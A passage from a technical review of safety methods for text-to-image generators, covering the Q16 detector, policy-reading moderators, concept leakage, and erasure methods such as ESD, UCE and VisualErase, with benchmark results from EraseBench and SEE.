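Some concepts are hard to erase even when their instances are fairly similar. Lee and colleagues regard nudity as more abstract than an object or a style because it often depends on a combination of cues, such as body posture and the amount of exposed skin. These cues also appear in images without nudity, such as bare skin in a photograph of swimmers or a reclining posture in one of someone asleep.

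They suggest this explains the results of an earlier method, Diff-QuickFix, which edits one matrix in the first block of CLIP's text encoder so that the target phrase behaves like a broader term. On 931 of the I2P prompts, the method reduced the share of flagged pictures from 24.8% to 7.1%. But the generator's pictures matched ordinary captions less well, with the CLIP score falling from 0.310 to 0.273. A stronger version, which pushed the first block's output in random directions, left only 0.75% flagged but lowered the score to 0.187.

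According to Lee and colleagues, the early layers hold partial features that many concepts share, and only the last layers combine them into a complete meaning. Changing those early features to remove nudity therefore damages other concepts too. Their method, HiRM, still changes only the first block, but it chooses the changes by their effect on the final block's output. They did not directly test whether posture and skin are the decisive cues, so this is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of why nudity is hard to remove. The same reasoning would apply even more to "harmful", because no fixed combination of visible features defines it.

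### Words of judgment as labels

Few experiments have tested evaluative words as labels for pictures in CLIP. The most direct comes from *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022), which introduced Q16, the detector behind many of the results above. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting wanted to find offensive or disturbing pictures in large collections. They selected the photographs from Crone and colleagues that had a clear average rating, 962 immoral and 712 moral, and used CLIP to compare each one with two sentences of the form "This image is about something" followed by a label.

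They tried four pairs of labels: bad and good behaviour, blameworthy and praiseworthy, immoral and moral, and negative and positive. The last pair worked best, even though the raters had judged morality. Conventional image classifiers trained on the ratings were right roughly 80% of the time, and CLIP did about as well with this pair. But CLIP recognized one of the two groups much better than the other, which suggested that at least one of the sentences was a poor choice.

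They then used a program to adjust the embeddings of the two sentences directly, so the vectors no longer had to correspond to words. The program left CLIP itself unchanged and adjusted the two vectors, together called Q16, until they separated the rated photographs as well as possible. With only 60 rated photographs, accuracy rose above 90%, and with the full training set of 1,506 it reached 96.3% on photographs that the program had not used.

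This result counts against a strict version of the one-vector argument. As in the Espresso filter, comparing a picture with two vectors measures it along a single direction. One direction correctly separated nearly all the photographs, though they represent about 50 moral concepts, including theft, discrimination and cruelty. Very different immoral scenes evidently share a component in CLIP's picture embeddings, and using 60 examples captured it better than using the labels. *Zero-Shot Defense Against Toxic Images via Inherent Multimodal Alignment in LVLMs* (2025) reports that a small network trained on CLIP's picture features sorted toxic pictures into eight categories better than the other methods tested.

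However, the test was easier because it left out the 1,267 photographs with middling ratings, 43% of the collection, where one would expect most of the borderline cases. The 96.3% result shows that a single direction can handle a broad concept, but it is little evidence of how well one can handle a vague concept.

No study appears to have isolated "harmful" as a label in a contrastive model, and the four pairs did not include it. The target phrase of Safe Latent Diffusion contains "harm" alongside 19 other items, so the results from Schramowski and colleagues do not show what that word contributes. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) provides related evidence from vision-language models that estimated how concrete a word is and how easily it evokes an image. Showing the models a matching picture could improve their estimates for concrete words but made them agree less with people on abstract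 ones. People given the same kind of pictures showed no comparable decline. The models may have particular trouble relating abstract words to pictures, although the pictures for those words were probably also worse matches.

### What Q16 measures

Researchers use Q16 to judge whether a measure has suppressed "inappropriate" content, so their results depend on which images it labels inappropriate. The ratings used to tune Q16 came from 1,812 online workers in the United States and 904 undergraduates at the University of Melbourne. A separate group of 476 people, about 90% from the United States and the rest from India, had found most of the photographs. Crone and colleagues had liberals, conservatives and moderates among the American workers rate every picture, but they recruited no raters outside the United States and Australia.

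They also excluded cartoons and other non-photographic images, so Q16's training data contained nothing like the mouse and the cat. That matters because I2P prompts contain many terms for artistic styles, and many of the pictures Q16 classifies imitate paintings or drawings.

Researchers also now use Q16 for a different purpose from the one the raters had in mind. The raters judged whether a photograph showed something immoral or praiseworthy, while Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting wanted to find pictures that might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety. A photograph of an operation shows nothing immoral but could well cause anxiety. When they applied Q16 to ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled pictures, it flagged 40,501. The most common classes were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, and hundreds of ticks and spiders were flagged too. They advised against removing pictures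 because Q16 had flagged them, and wanted people to check the results. Studies that report the percentage of flagged pictures usually skip this check.

Using Q16 to test these measures is also somewhat circular, because every stage relies on CLIP. Lexica used CLIP to find the pictures behind the I2P prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes its prompts with CLIP, the prototypes are differences between CLIP embeddings, and Q16 classifies the results with CLIP's image encoder. If that encoder does not distinguish a scene of quiet intimidation from an ordinary conversation, prompts for such scenes are less likely to be in the test set, no prototype will represent them, and Q16 will not flag them. The measure would then appear to work despite missing these scenes.

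Checking with Q16 is only partly circular, because its two vectors come from human ratings. It can therefore flag content that a target phrase misses, provided the image encoder represents that content. A detector not based on CLIP would be a useful check, but it would make its own errors. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports on OpenAI's moderation service, which assigns pictures to fixed categories. When the service flagged a generated picture as sexually explicit, it was right 98.2% of the time (its precision), but it found only 30.4% of the explicit pictures (its recall). According to the study, the problem persists at every threshold.

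The same generator could look dangerous when measured with Q16, which flags too much, and fairly safe when measured with OpenAI's service, which flags too little. Researchers still use Q16 to label data. *ShieldCLIP* (2026), which trains a safer version of CLIP, counts a generated picture as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flags it.

### Moderators that read a written policy

A vision-language model can take a whole policy along with the picture, so developers don't have to reduce their rules to a category word, but the rules can still be vague. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, argue that a rule such as "should not depict sexual images" leaves many cases that even human experts find hard to judge. Their method, CLUE, developed at Meta, first has a language model score each rule from 1 to 10 for objectivity and rewrite it until it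 scores at least 9.

One of the resulting rules forbids people or animals with visible, bloody injuries that seem to cause imminent death. CLUE splits it into conditions that a model can check separately:

(a person is visible OR an animal is visible) AND the body has visible, bloody injuries AND the injuries seem to cause imminent death

The photograph of the operation meets the first two conditions but presumably not the last, so the rule permits it, and no one has to decide whether surgery is violence. The rule also permits the cartoon, because the cat isn't bleeding. The rule can be this definite because it leaves out many other pictures that people would call violent, and the policy needs further rules for those.

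CLUE first uses CLIP to save time by skipping any rule whose cosine similarity to the picture is below 0.22. A vision-language model then checks the conditions of the remaining rules. Its answers can be biased. For example, one model reported a slit throat because there was blood on the ground and on an animal's legs. CLUE therefore also runs the question without the picture, or with the central object removed, and measures how much the answer changes. With the largest model tested, CLUE classified 94.8% of pictures correctly and found 95.9% of the unsafe ones. But if the similarity check wrongly skips a rule, the vision-language model never checks it.

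Models that read policies are not always better than a list of phrases. Piao and colleagues compiled F1 scores for the *UnsafeBench* categories. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 100. They trained SafeGuard-VL themselves.

| Classifier | Sexual | Violence | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 78.5 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.5 | 69.1 | 24.5 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 72.9 | 57.5 | 24.1 |
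| SafeGuard-VL | 89.0 | 70.5 | 50.6 |

On sexual content, the 17 phrases from 2022 did better than two of the three vision-language models. Short phrases seem to work reasonably well for a category with visible features and few disputes about meaning. All three newer models had more trouble with hate, which often depends on what a symbol means and who is using it.

Following an unfamiliar policy is harder still. One of the five policies that Piao and colleagues wrote permits photographs of guns in museums. QwenGuard, a moderation model trained on one fixed policy, rejected a revolver in a display case, while a version of SafeGuard-VL accepted it. QwenGuard scored 84.6 on the benchmark for its own policy but averaged only 32.8 across the five new ones. The best version of SafeGuard-VL averaged 49.4, barely more than the 48.7 of the general-purpose model it was built from.

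Some of these scores look better than they are. Under the strictest policy, 59% of the pictures are unsafe, so a program that blocked everything would have an F1 of about 74 out of 100 (2 × 0.59 / 1.59). No model in the main comparison reached that figure. Most models scored highest under the two strictest policies, and none scored above 24 under a policy that permits sexually suggestive content. Piao and colleagues suspect that the models' built-in safety standards don't match the written rules.

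*SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, addresses this in training. The model was trained on the same content under different rules, for example with an exemption added, and the correct answer was recomputed each time, so it could not succeed by memorizing which content is unsafe. In use, it checks content against each rule and names the one that applies. Its average accuracy under changed rules was 74%, compared with 65% for the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B.

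*SafeAtlas-VL* describes a model that assigns each picture one of five safety labels, which leaves room for borderline cases. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025) uses earlier decisions as precedents instead of written rules, with 16 example pictures for each policy. SingGuard accepts either detailed rules with exceptions or plain category names. If a developer gives it only the word "harmful", what that covers depends on the model.

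## Leakage: prohibited content that appears without being named

Leakage occurs when a picture contains the target concept although the prompt did not name it and a developer has filtered, subtracted or erased it. For example, a prompt for "a crowd after the match" might produce a riot even though a developer has erased "violence". If the prompt contains a synonym of the target phrase, the fault is paraphrase sensitivity, because the user did ask for the content.

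"Leakage" can also mean that one object's attribute appears on another. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) call this attribute leakage in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They asked image generators for pairs of objects, such as a wooden bench and a bird, after erasing one of the two. With "bench" erased, some pictures showed a wooden bird. The second object took on the first one's attribute in 35% of cases in the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, and in 52% to 61% after erasure, depending on the method. A wooden bird is not prohibited content. The fault would matter for safety if the attribute itself were prohibited, but the tests covered only size, colour and material.

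Another problem is residual knowledge, which is information about an erased concept that remains in the generator's weights even though ordinary prompts no longer bring it out. It becomes leakage only when a harmless prompt brings it out.

### How harmless words call up prohibited content

A generator learns which pictures go with which captions, and captions omit most of what pictures show. Suppose 1,000 training pictures have captions mentioning a party, and 300 of them show people drinking alcohol, although hardly any captions mention it. A generator that reproduces these proportions will show alcohol in about 30% of its party pictures. Blocking the word "alcohol" in prompts does not change this, because the generator has learned to associate alcohol with the word "party".

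Guidance can strengthen such an association. In the idealised account from Ho and Salimans, guidance raises the implicit classifier's probability to the power s. For a prompt c and some prohibited content v, this gives

odds with guidance = odds(v) · [odds(v | c) / odds(v)]^s

Suppose the content appears in 10% of all pictures and 20% of those that fit the prompt. The odds are 1/9 and 1/4, so the ratio in the brackets is 2.25. At s = 1 the formula returns the original 20%. At s = 2 the odds are 1/9 × 2.25² = 0.56, which is a probability of 36%, and at the common value of 7.5 the probability is 98%. Real generators do not follow the formula this closely, and the calculation ignores everything else in the pictures, so 98% is not a realistic forecast. But the example shows how content that is only somewhat more common with a prompt could become much more common in the output.

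*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) reports that a few of the words that most often accompany a cartoon character's name in LAION's captions can be enough to produce the character without the name. Rewriting the prompts and adding negative prompts reduced the number of characters detected from 30 to 5. Including the character's name in the negative prompt was important to this reduction, so a target phrase can reduce leakage if the program applies it during generation.

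### Toxicity scores and the country experiment

A prompt's wording may reveal little about the picture it produces. The toxicity scorer flagged only 1.5% of the I2P prompts, yet the detectors flagged 34% to 52% of the pictures generated without protection, depending on the category. Schramowski and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.22 between a prompt's toxicity and its share of inappropriate pictures. They conclude that suppressing "bad" words in prompts is not a reliable safeguard.

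The test may understate how strong the link is in general. Nearly all the prompts have low toxicity scores, and the team found them through pictures that resembled forbidden keywords, both of which reduce the variation needed to detect a correlation. The scorer, Perspective API, was also built to find abusive comments, and a prompt can describe a nude figure or a wound politely. Some low-scoring prompts therefore do name the prohibited content, so the cases outside the 1.5% are not all leakage.

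The experiment with country adjectives and the word "body" is better controlled. Schramowski and colleagues used the same starting noise and settings for every country, so the gap between Japan (over 75% nude pictures) and the average (35%) came from the adjective. The team chose an ambiguous template to expose biases, and the word "body" makes nudity more likely than it is with most prompts. But they had also expected pictures of flags and comparisons of average body shapes with lightly dressed people, and the prompts for some countries did produce these.

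The training data had a similar pattern. About 90% of the 100 training pictures closest to Japan's phrase in CLIP's space were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across countries. India, Indonesia and Thailand were also among the top five. In these data, the word "Japanese" frequently occurred with prohibited content, although it doesn't name any.

Safe Latent Diffusion cut these shares to 12% for Japan and 9.25% on average. It calculates its correction from the unfinished picture, so it can respond to nudity taking shape there even when nothing in the prompt is suspicious. A filter on finished pictures can also catch nudity that the prompt doesn't suggest. A safeguard that only compares the prompt with the target phrase can do much less, since "japanese body" may be no closer to "nudity" than many prompts that produce clothed people.

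### Removing the pictures behind an association

If leakage comes from the training pictures, removing the prohibited ones should reduce it. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered sexual pictures out of its training data. With that model, the country prompts produced nudity in 12% of cases, and in 6% with safety guidance. The improvement on the sexual I2P prompts was much smaller. The text encoder had also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training pictures.

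In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of unsafe training pictures on a model's output. They trained the same text-to-image model on collections of 100,000 to 8 million pictures, of which between 0% and 9.6% were unsafe, and checked 10,000 pictures from each resulting model with four safety classifiers. For a fixed amount of training, the share of unsafe output depended on the proportion of unsafe training pictures, not their number. Filtering out a given fraction of the unsafe pictures therefore helped as much with 8 million pictures as with 1 million, and it did not measurably reduce picture quality.

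After the team removed every training picture that any of the four classifiers had flagged, 13.6% of the output was still unsafe. The figure was 23.1% when the training pictures were real instead of synthetic. Some of this may be false alarms. The generator may also combine parts that are harmless separately, and the text encoder brings associations from its own training. Friedrich and colleagues found that the choice of encoder made a difference. Further training, even on entirely safe pictures, raised the unsafe share by 8.7 percentage points.

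### Erasing a category while its members remain

Leakage can also occur when the prompt names a member of the erased category rather than the category. Someone who erases "vehicle" presumably wants cars and buses to disappear too. Saha and colleagues built the SEE benchmark to test this. It arranges 79 everyday objects in a tree under 11 categories, so that "car" and "bus" are below "vehicle", and "red car" and "small red car" are below "car". Each object can have one of three sizes or none, one of three colours or none, and one of three materials or none, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total.

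For any concept a developer erases, the tree defines an erase set and a preserve set. The erase set contains the concept and everything below it, so for "cup" it includes the plain word and 63 variants, up to "large blue metallic cup". The preserve set contains everything else. A perfect method would stop the generator from drawing anything in the erase set without changing how it draws the preserve set, but the edited generators also got worse at drawing objects in the preserve set, which is over-broad suppression.

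The team tested UCE, ESD and four later erasure methods (RECE, MACE, SPM and AdvUnlearn) on Stable Diffusion 1.4, generating four pictures per prompt. CLIP and three vision-language models checked whether the object was present. Before erasure, CLIP recognised the object in 93% of pictures for prompts in the erase set. After erasure, it still recognised the object in 23% to 34% of them, depending on the method.

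The plain word was easier to suppress than its variants, and variants with more attributes survived more often. With "cup" erased, CLIP found a cup in fewer than 10% of the pictures generated for "cup", for each of the four methods with published figures. In another example, none of the edited generators drew a bird for "a bird", but they did for "a red bird". This shows how closely an edit can be tied to the exact phrase, though it is not leakage in the strict sense, because the prompt contains the erased word. One possible reason is that the text encoder's vector for "bird" depends on the words before it, so the edited generator receives a different vector from the one used for the erasure.

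Erasing a category often had almost no effect on its members. The table gives the share of pictures in which CLIP recognised the category when the prompt named one of its members, with or without attributes.

| Erased category | Some members | Before erasure | After erasure (range over six methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | car, bus, bicycle | 96% | 92–95% |
| Animal | bird, dog, zebra | 93% | 90–95% |
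| Food | pizza, apple, cake | 94% | 88–94% |
| Furniture | chair, couch, bed | 97% | 89–97% |
| Accessory | backpack, tie, umbrella | 92% | 75–82% |
| Kitchen | cup, fork, bowl | 95% | 59–66% |
| Indoor | book, clock, vase | 86% | 57–62% |

The share stayed above 80% for every method in seven of the 11 categories. (The paper's text gives the number as eight, but its table shows seven.) The larger reductions for "kitchen" and "indoor" may not mean that the objects disappeared. A fork is not a kind of kitchen, so CLIP may have chosen the label "kitchen" less often because the generator drew the fork without a kitchen around it.

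These results come from a benchmark of ordinary objects, with no violence or other prohibited content. Still, "vehicle" is a much clearer category than "violence", and its members are easy to list. If erasing "vehicle" barely affects cars and bicycles, a developer cannot assume that erasing "violence" will remove riots and gunfights.

The generators still drew the object when all the variants of "couch" or "teddy bear" were erased at once. Erasing the variants one after another was much more effective, although two of the methods still produced objects that looked like couches. Erasing variants this way requires a complete list of them, which is feasible for cups but not for harmful pictures.

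### Avoiding a concept and destroying it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways that concept erasure can stop a generator from drawing dogs on request. In guidance-based avoidance, the generator stops connecting the word with dogs, so the prompt steers generation elsewhere, but the generator can still draw them. In destruction-based removal, training lowers the probability of dog pictures, whatever the prompt.

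UCE and ESD mostly avoid the concept. A simple way to destroy it is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training. The program shows the network pictures of the concept and adjusts the weights so that its noise predictions for them get worse. Another method, the task vector, first trains a copy of the network to produce the concept more often, then moves the original weights W₀ in the opposite direction:

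W = W₀ − α · (W₊ − W₀)

Here W₊ contains the weights of the copy, and α sets the strength of the erasure.

The two mechanisms tend to replace the concept with different kinds of pictures. Lu and colleagues tracked the output for the erased word as they strengthened the erasure, using 25 pictures per concept. With gradient ascent and the task vector, the pictures moved steadily away from the original concept and often settled on one similar replacement. With ESD, the pictures became varied, like those made without a prompt, and stronger erasure changed them less and less.

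The table shows how often an image classifier recognised the erased concept when the prompt named it, and how often it recognised unrelated concepts. RECE extends UCE by repeatedly finding and removing embeddings that still produce the concept. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and then trains against them.

| Method | Main mechanism | Erased concept recognised | Unrelated concepts recognised |
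|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Avoidance | 4.4% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | Avoidance | 3.6% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | Avoidance | 1.0% | 70.4% |
| RECE | Mixed | 4.0% | 71.7% |
| Task vector | Mostly destruction | 2.2% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | Mixed | 0.0% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | Destruction | 0.6% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful in the third column, so a test that uses only the concept's name hardly distinguishes the mechanisms. Further tests could bring the concept back much more often after avoidance than after destruction, although task vectors, STEREO and RECE resisted some of these tests and not others. The methods that came closest to destruction did the most damage to unrelated concepts, as the last column shows.

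The distinction between avoidance and destruction suggests that avoidance protects mainly against prompts that resemble the target phrase. If the model associates "party" with alcohol independently of the word "alcohol", redirecting that word may leave the association intact. Destruction should help with both prompts, because it makes the model less likely to produce pictures of alcohol at all. This is an inference, as Lu and colleagues did not measure how often harmless prompts produced an erased concept. They studied ten objects and three artists' styles, and explicitly left out abstract concepts such as violence. The inference also partly conflicts with the earlier finding that ESD-u is suited to removing nudity that the prompt does not mention. Avoidance may therefore protect against some prompts that do not resemble the phrase, depending on which weights the developer changes.

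### Redirecting the developing picture

*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to erase a concept from the picture as it forms while limiting the damage to everything else. It defines the concept through pairs of pictures, one containing the concept and the other edited to remove it. For Van Gogh's style, the edited picture is a realistic version of the same scene. For the singer Taylor Swift, it has a different, synthetic face with the same pose and expression. For nudity, the editing program adds clothing.

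The program adds noise to the original picture and trains the generator to recover the counterpart from it. If z is the compressed original, r the compressed counterpart and ε the added noise, the noisy picture is

zₜ = αₜ z + σₜ ε

where αₜ and σₜ set the proportions of picture and noise at step t. The prediction that leads from this noisy picture to the counterpart is

goal = (zₜ − αₜ r) / σₜ = ε + (αₜ / σₜ) · (z − r)

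The goal is thus the real noise plus a multiple of the difference between the two pictures, so it equals the real noise wherever the pictures are identical. The generator learns to treat the prohibited part of the picture as if it were noise. For a single entry with z = 1.0, r = 0.5, ε = 0.2, αₜ = 0.8 and σₜ = 0.6, the noisy value is 0.92 and the goal is 0.87. Subtracting 0.6 × 0.87 from 0.92 and dividing by 0.8 gives 0.5, the value in the counterpart.

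The program trains the generator towards this goal twice, once with the original picture's prompt and once with the empty text. Training with the empty text should make the erasure less dependent on words. A third part of the training shows the generator noisy versions of the counterparts and keeps its predictions close to those of the unedited model, so that it can still draw ordinary scenes.

The next table gives the results for prompts that ask for the concept. The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an FID of 14.0 (lower is better) and a CLIP score of 26.6 for ordinary captions.

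| Target concept | Training pairs | Concept recognised before | Concept recognised after | FID after | CLIP score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 1,000 | 76% | 0% | 14.7 | 26.5 |
| Taylor Swift | 50 | 100% | 0% | 13.8 | 26.7 |
| Nudity | 109 | 35.6% | 0% | 15.5 | 26.6 |

STEREO also reached 0% for all three concepts with such prompts, but its FID was worse, at 15.7 to 18.3. STEREO and VisualErase differed more in tests that tried to recover the concepts by other means. The highest success rate against VisualErase was 0% for the style, 8% for the singer and 0.1% for nudity, while against STEREO it was at least 46% for each concept.

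Xiang and colleagues also trained versions without some of the parts. When they trained only with the prompt, they could still recover Van Gogh's style in 66% of cases without using any text. Training only with the empty text reduced this to 2%, and combining the two reduced it to 0%. But combined training without the third part, the counterparts, raised the FID to 22.0, so they were needed to keep the generator's ordinary pictures intact.

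None of these tests directly measured leakage by counting how often harmless prompts produced the concept. The low recovery rates without text make it plausible that VisualErase would reduce leakage, since a harmless prompt can only trigger, by association, content that the generator can still draw. The image-quality tests used everyday captions, so they provide little evidence about permitted pictures close to the target concept. In some of the nudity examples, the generator produced a blur where clothing should have been.

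*EGLOCE* (2026) describes a method that requires no retraining. During generation, the program repeatedly adjusts the noisy picture to lower two penalties, one for closeness to the target concept and one for departing from the user's prompt. The method doesn't need pairs of pictures, but the first penalty still depends on how the program represents the target concept.

VisualErase uses image pairs instead of a target phrase to specify what to remove. A face, a painting style or missing clothing has a fairly obvious counterpart, and detectors can find the part of the picture to edit. For "violence", someone would first have to collect images of bloodshed, gunfights and riots, and then decide what a riot should look like without violence.

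## Paraphrase sensitivity: the same content in other words

A developer who erases "cat" from an image generator presumably wants kittens to disappear too. If the edited generator no longer draws a cat on request but still draws a kitten, the erasure is paraphrase-sensitive, meaning that its effect depends on the developer's choice of words.

### Why a synonym can escape

Training on one phrase changes how the generator responds to that phrase's embedding and to nearby embeddings. A synonym has its own embedding, so the training may change the generator's response to it only partly or not at all.

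Suppose an edit removes the direction of the target phrase from every text embedding. If a synonym's embedding has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the phrase, the edit leaves a remainder of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. At a similarity of 0.5, the remainder has length 0.87. Whether the remainder still produces the forbidden content depends on what the network has learned to generate from it. If the target is "cat", the remainder of "kitten" might encode only youth, or it might also encode fur and whiskers.

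A concept also covers more of the embedding space than any list of words. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding random noise to the embedding of "nudity" in the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model produced 100 unsafe pictures without noise, 91 at a noise level of 0.3, 48 at 0.5 and 4 at 0.8. Many embeddings that match no word therefore still produce nudity, and an edit confined to the phrase's exact position would miss them.

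The text encoder adds a further difficulty by mixing information between the words of a prompt. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semantic Surgery* that traces of a concept end up in the vectors of other words, and that the generator can reconstruct the concept from those traces. This may be another reason why generators in the SEE benchmark that no longer drew "a bird" still drew "a red bird".

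### EraseBench

The most detailed measurements of paraphrase sensitivity come from EraseBench, a benchmark by Amara and colleagues that covers more than 100 concepts. For each concept to be erased, a language model generated paraphrases, which should also disappear, and similar concepts, which should stay. People then removed concepts that image generators couldn't draw reliably. Another language model wrote more than ten prompts per concept, ranging from two words to a full scene, and the image generator made ten pictures for each prompt.

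The team tested ESD, UCE, MACE, Receler and AdvUnlearn on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the empty text as the replacement concept where a method needed one. MACE trains a small add-on for each concept and merges it into the cross-attention layers. Receler inserts small extra layers after cross-attention and trains them against prompts that bring the concept back. AdvUnlearn combines training against such prompts with ESD's objective.

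CLIP then checked whether each picture showed what its prompt described. The table gives the averages for ten animals. A perfect method would score 0 in the first two columns and match the unedited model in the third.

| Method | Erased concept recognised | Paraphrases recognised | Similar permitted concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% |
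| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% |

Every method suppressed the erased word better than its paraphrases. The difference was 4 points before erasure and between 12 and 30 points afterwards. Receler and AdvUnlearn would score about equally on a test that used only the erased word, but AdvUnlearn left almost twice as many paraphrases recognisable. UCE was the weakest at removing paraphrases and the best at sparing similar animals.

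### Erasing "cat"

The results for single words vary more than the averages suggest. This table shows the fraction of pictures in which CLIP recognised each animal after the team erased "cat".

| Method | Cat | Kitten | Tabby | British Shorthair | Tiger | Lynx | Panther |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| ESD | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
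| UCE | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| MACE | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Receler | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

With ESD, recognition fell to 0.14 for "cat" but only to 0.29 for "kitten" and 0.47 for "British Shorthair". Receler suppressed all three paraphrases, but it also cut "tiger" to 0.27 and "lynx" to 0.12. AdvUnlearn suppressed "tabby" as effectively as "cat" but left "kitten" at 0.87, so a developer who had checked only "cat" and "tabby" would have missed the gap. Hot air balloons and houses stayed at 1.00 with every method, so the damage was confined to concepts close to the phrase.

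That neighbourhood doesn't match the concept exactly. When UCE erased "goat", recognition of sheep fell from 0.99 to 0.37, while Nubian goats stayed at 0.70 and Boer goats at 0.71, so the edit harmed a permitted animal more than two breeds of the forbidden one. After ESD, UCE or MACE had erased "seal", CLIP recognised seals in more of the pictures for that word than before (0.67 to 0.74, up from 0.53), although recognition of harbor seals and fur seals fell. The word's several meanings may partly explain this.

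Receler's harm to similar animals may be less typical than the cat example suggests. Receler averages only 32% on the similar animals listed for "cat", "goat" and "seal", compared with 65% on those for all ten erased animals. Either it averaged much higher on those for the other seven, or one of these figures is wrong.

### What counts as a paraphrase

Many of EraseBench's paraphrases name kinds of a thing rather than synonyms for it. Tabbies and British Shorthairs are kinds of cat, and the paraphrases for "spider" are the black widow, the tarantula and the daddy longlegs. The scores therefore combine two faults, missing a synonym and missing a member of a category. SEE measured the second with "vehicle". A developer would want to avoid both, but a synonym list would fix only the first.

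For artists, the paraphrase is a description of the style without the painter's name. ESD reduced recognition to 15.1% for the names of 15 artists but only to 61.9% for the descriptions, from 80.7% in the unedited model. MACE had the lowest recognition for the descriptions, at 36.7%. It isn't clear that a perfect method should reach zero on the descriptions. The one for Van Gogh mentions Post-Impressionism and swirling brushstrokes, which also fit paintings that a developer may want to allow.

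EraseBench also includes some sensitive terms, such as "nudity", paraphrased as "naked body", and "blood", paraphrased as "red bodily fluid". For these, Amara and colleagues report only a score that combines all three measures, so the effect of the wording can't be isolated. In one of the sets, "protest" is the concept to erase and "riot" is the related concept to keep, but many content policies would require the opposite.

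Using CLIP to judge the pictures is another weakness, because its labels can be unreliable for closely related concepts. In pictures from the unedited generator, it recognised a "goat" only 37% of the time but a "Nubian goat" 98% of the time. As a check, the team had Gemini 1.5 answer questions about the content of 6,246 pictures from three of the methods. For prompts about concepts that should have been kept, the score fell from 77.6 to 74.3 with UCE, 68.6 with AdvUnlearn and 67.9 with MACE. UCE did the least damage by both measures, but the Gemini check has no separate figures for paraphrases.

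Two further experiments tested possible remedies. When the team told the model to preserve tigers, panthers and other relatives of the cat, pictures of those animals improved, but cats, the erased concept, gradually came back. Erasing a word together with its paraphrases worked better, removing the target more thoroughly and distorting pictures of similar concepts less. Those pictures had a quality score of 78.3, compared with 71.9 for erasing the word alone and 71.4 for erasing it with unrelated words.

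### Training on many prompts

Pham and colleagues argue that a keyword is a single point in a concept that covers a whole region. Their method, Diversified Unlearning, replaces the keyword with a set of prompts that place the concept in different contexts. It is an addition to existing erasure methods. For those that retrain the network's noise predictions, such as ESD, it minimises the average over many contexts k of

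‖ε(zₜ, k + c) − ε₀(zₜ, k + r)‖²

where ε₀ is the original network, ε the one in training, c the target phrase and r the replacement concept. To erase the actor Henry Cavill, for example, the network learns to treat "a photo of Henry Cavill waving" like "a photo of a man waving". Both prompts contain the waving, so training has no reason to change it. This is meant to protect permitted content while making the erasure work in more situations.

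A language model writes about 20 such prompts per concept, and a recognition model discards those that don't reliably produce the target.

UCE needs a different version because it computes new cross-attention weights from text embeddings alone. Using the embedding of a whole prompt as the target would therefore also erase "waving" and "smiling". Instead, the program mixes the name's vector, at a weight of 0.999, with the vectors of related terms such as "a man" or "an actor".

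In the main experiment, Pham and colleagues erased ten celebrities at once. A vision-language model rated how closely each picture resembled the person in the prompt, and the table converts these ratings to a 0–100 scale. AP, AGE and ACE are newer methods that, like ESD, retrain the noise predictions.

| Method | Erased celebrities, keyword | Erased celebrities, varied prompts | Other celebrities, keyword | Other celebrities, varied prompts |
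|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.8 | 5.5 | 31.7 | 46.2 |
| UCE | 4.5 | 2.8 | 31.4 | 24.4 |
| AP | 13.6 | 6.1 | 15.0 | 51.2 |
| AGE | 18.8 | 12.6 | 7.0 | 12.6 |
| ACE | 29.5 | 13.5 | 76.7 | 75.1 |

Erasure improved for all five methods, and resemblance fell by about half for three of them. Retention improved a great deal for ESD and AP. The paper describes the gains in retention as consistent too, but on this measure UCE lost 7 points and ACE nearly 2. (Both did improve on a different measure, the CLIP similarity between the new pictures and the original model's.)

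Tests with five everyday objects, including a church and a parachute, show that the improvement comes from prompts that place the object in a setting. For plain prompts, ESD kept the object out of an image classifier's top five guesses in 93.4% of pictures. When the prompt added a setting, such as a stage during band practice, the figure dropped to 64.4%, even though the prompt still named the object. Training on varied prompts made the erasure less dependent on exact wording, raising the second figure to 86.4%, but it weakened the effect on plain prompts, lowering the first to 69.2%. AP showed the same tradeoff.

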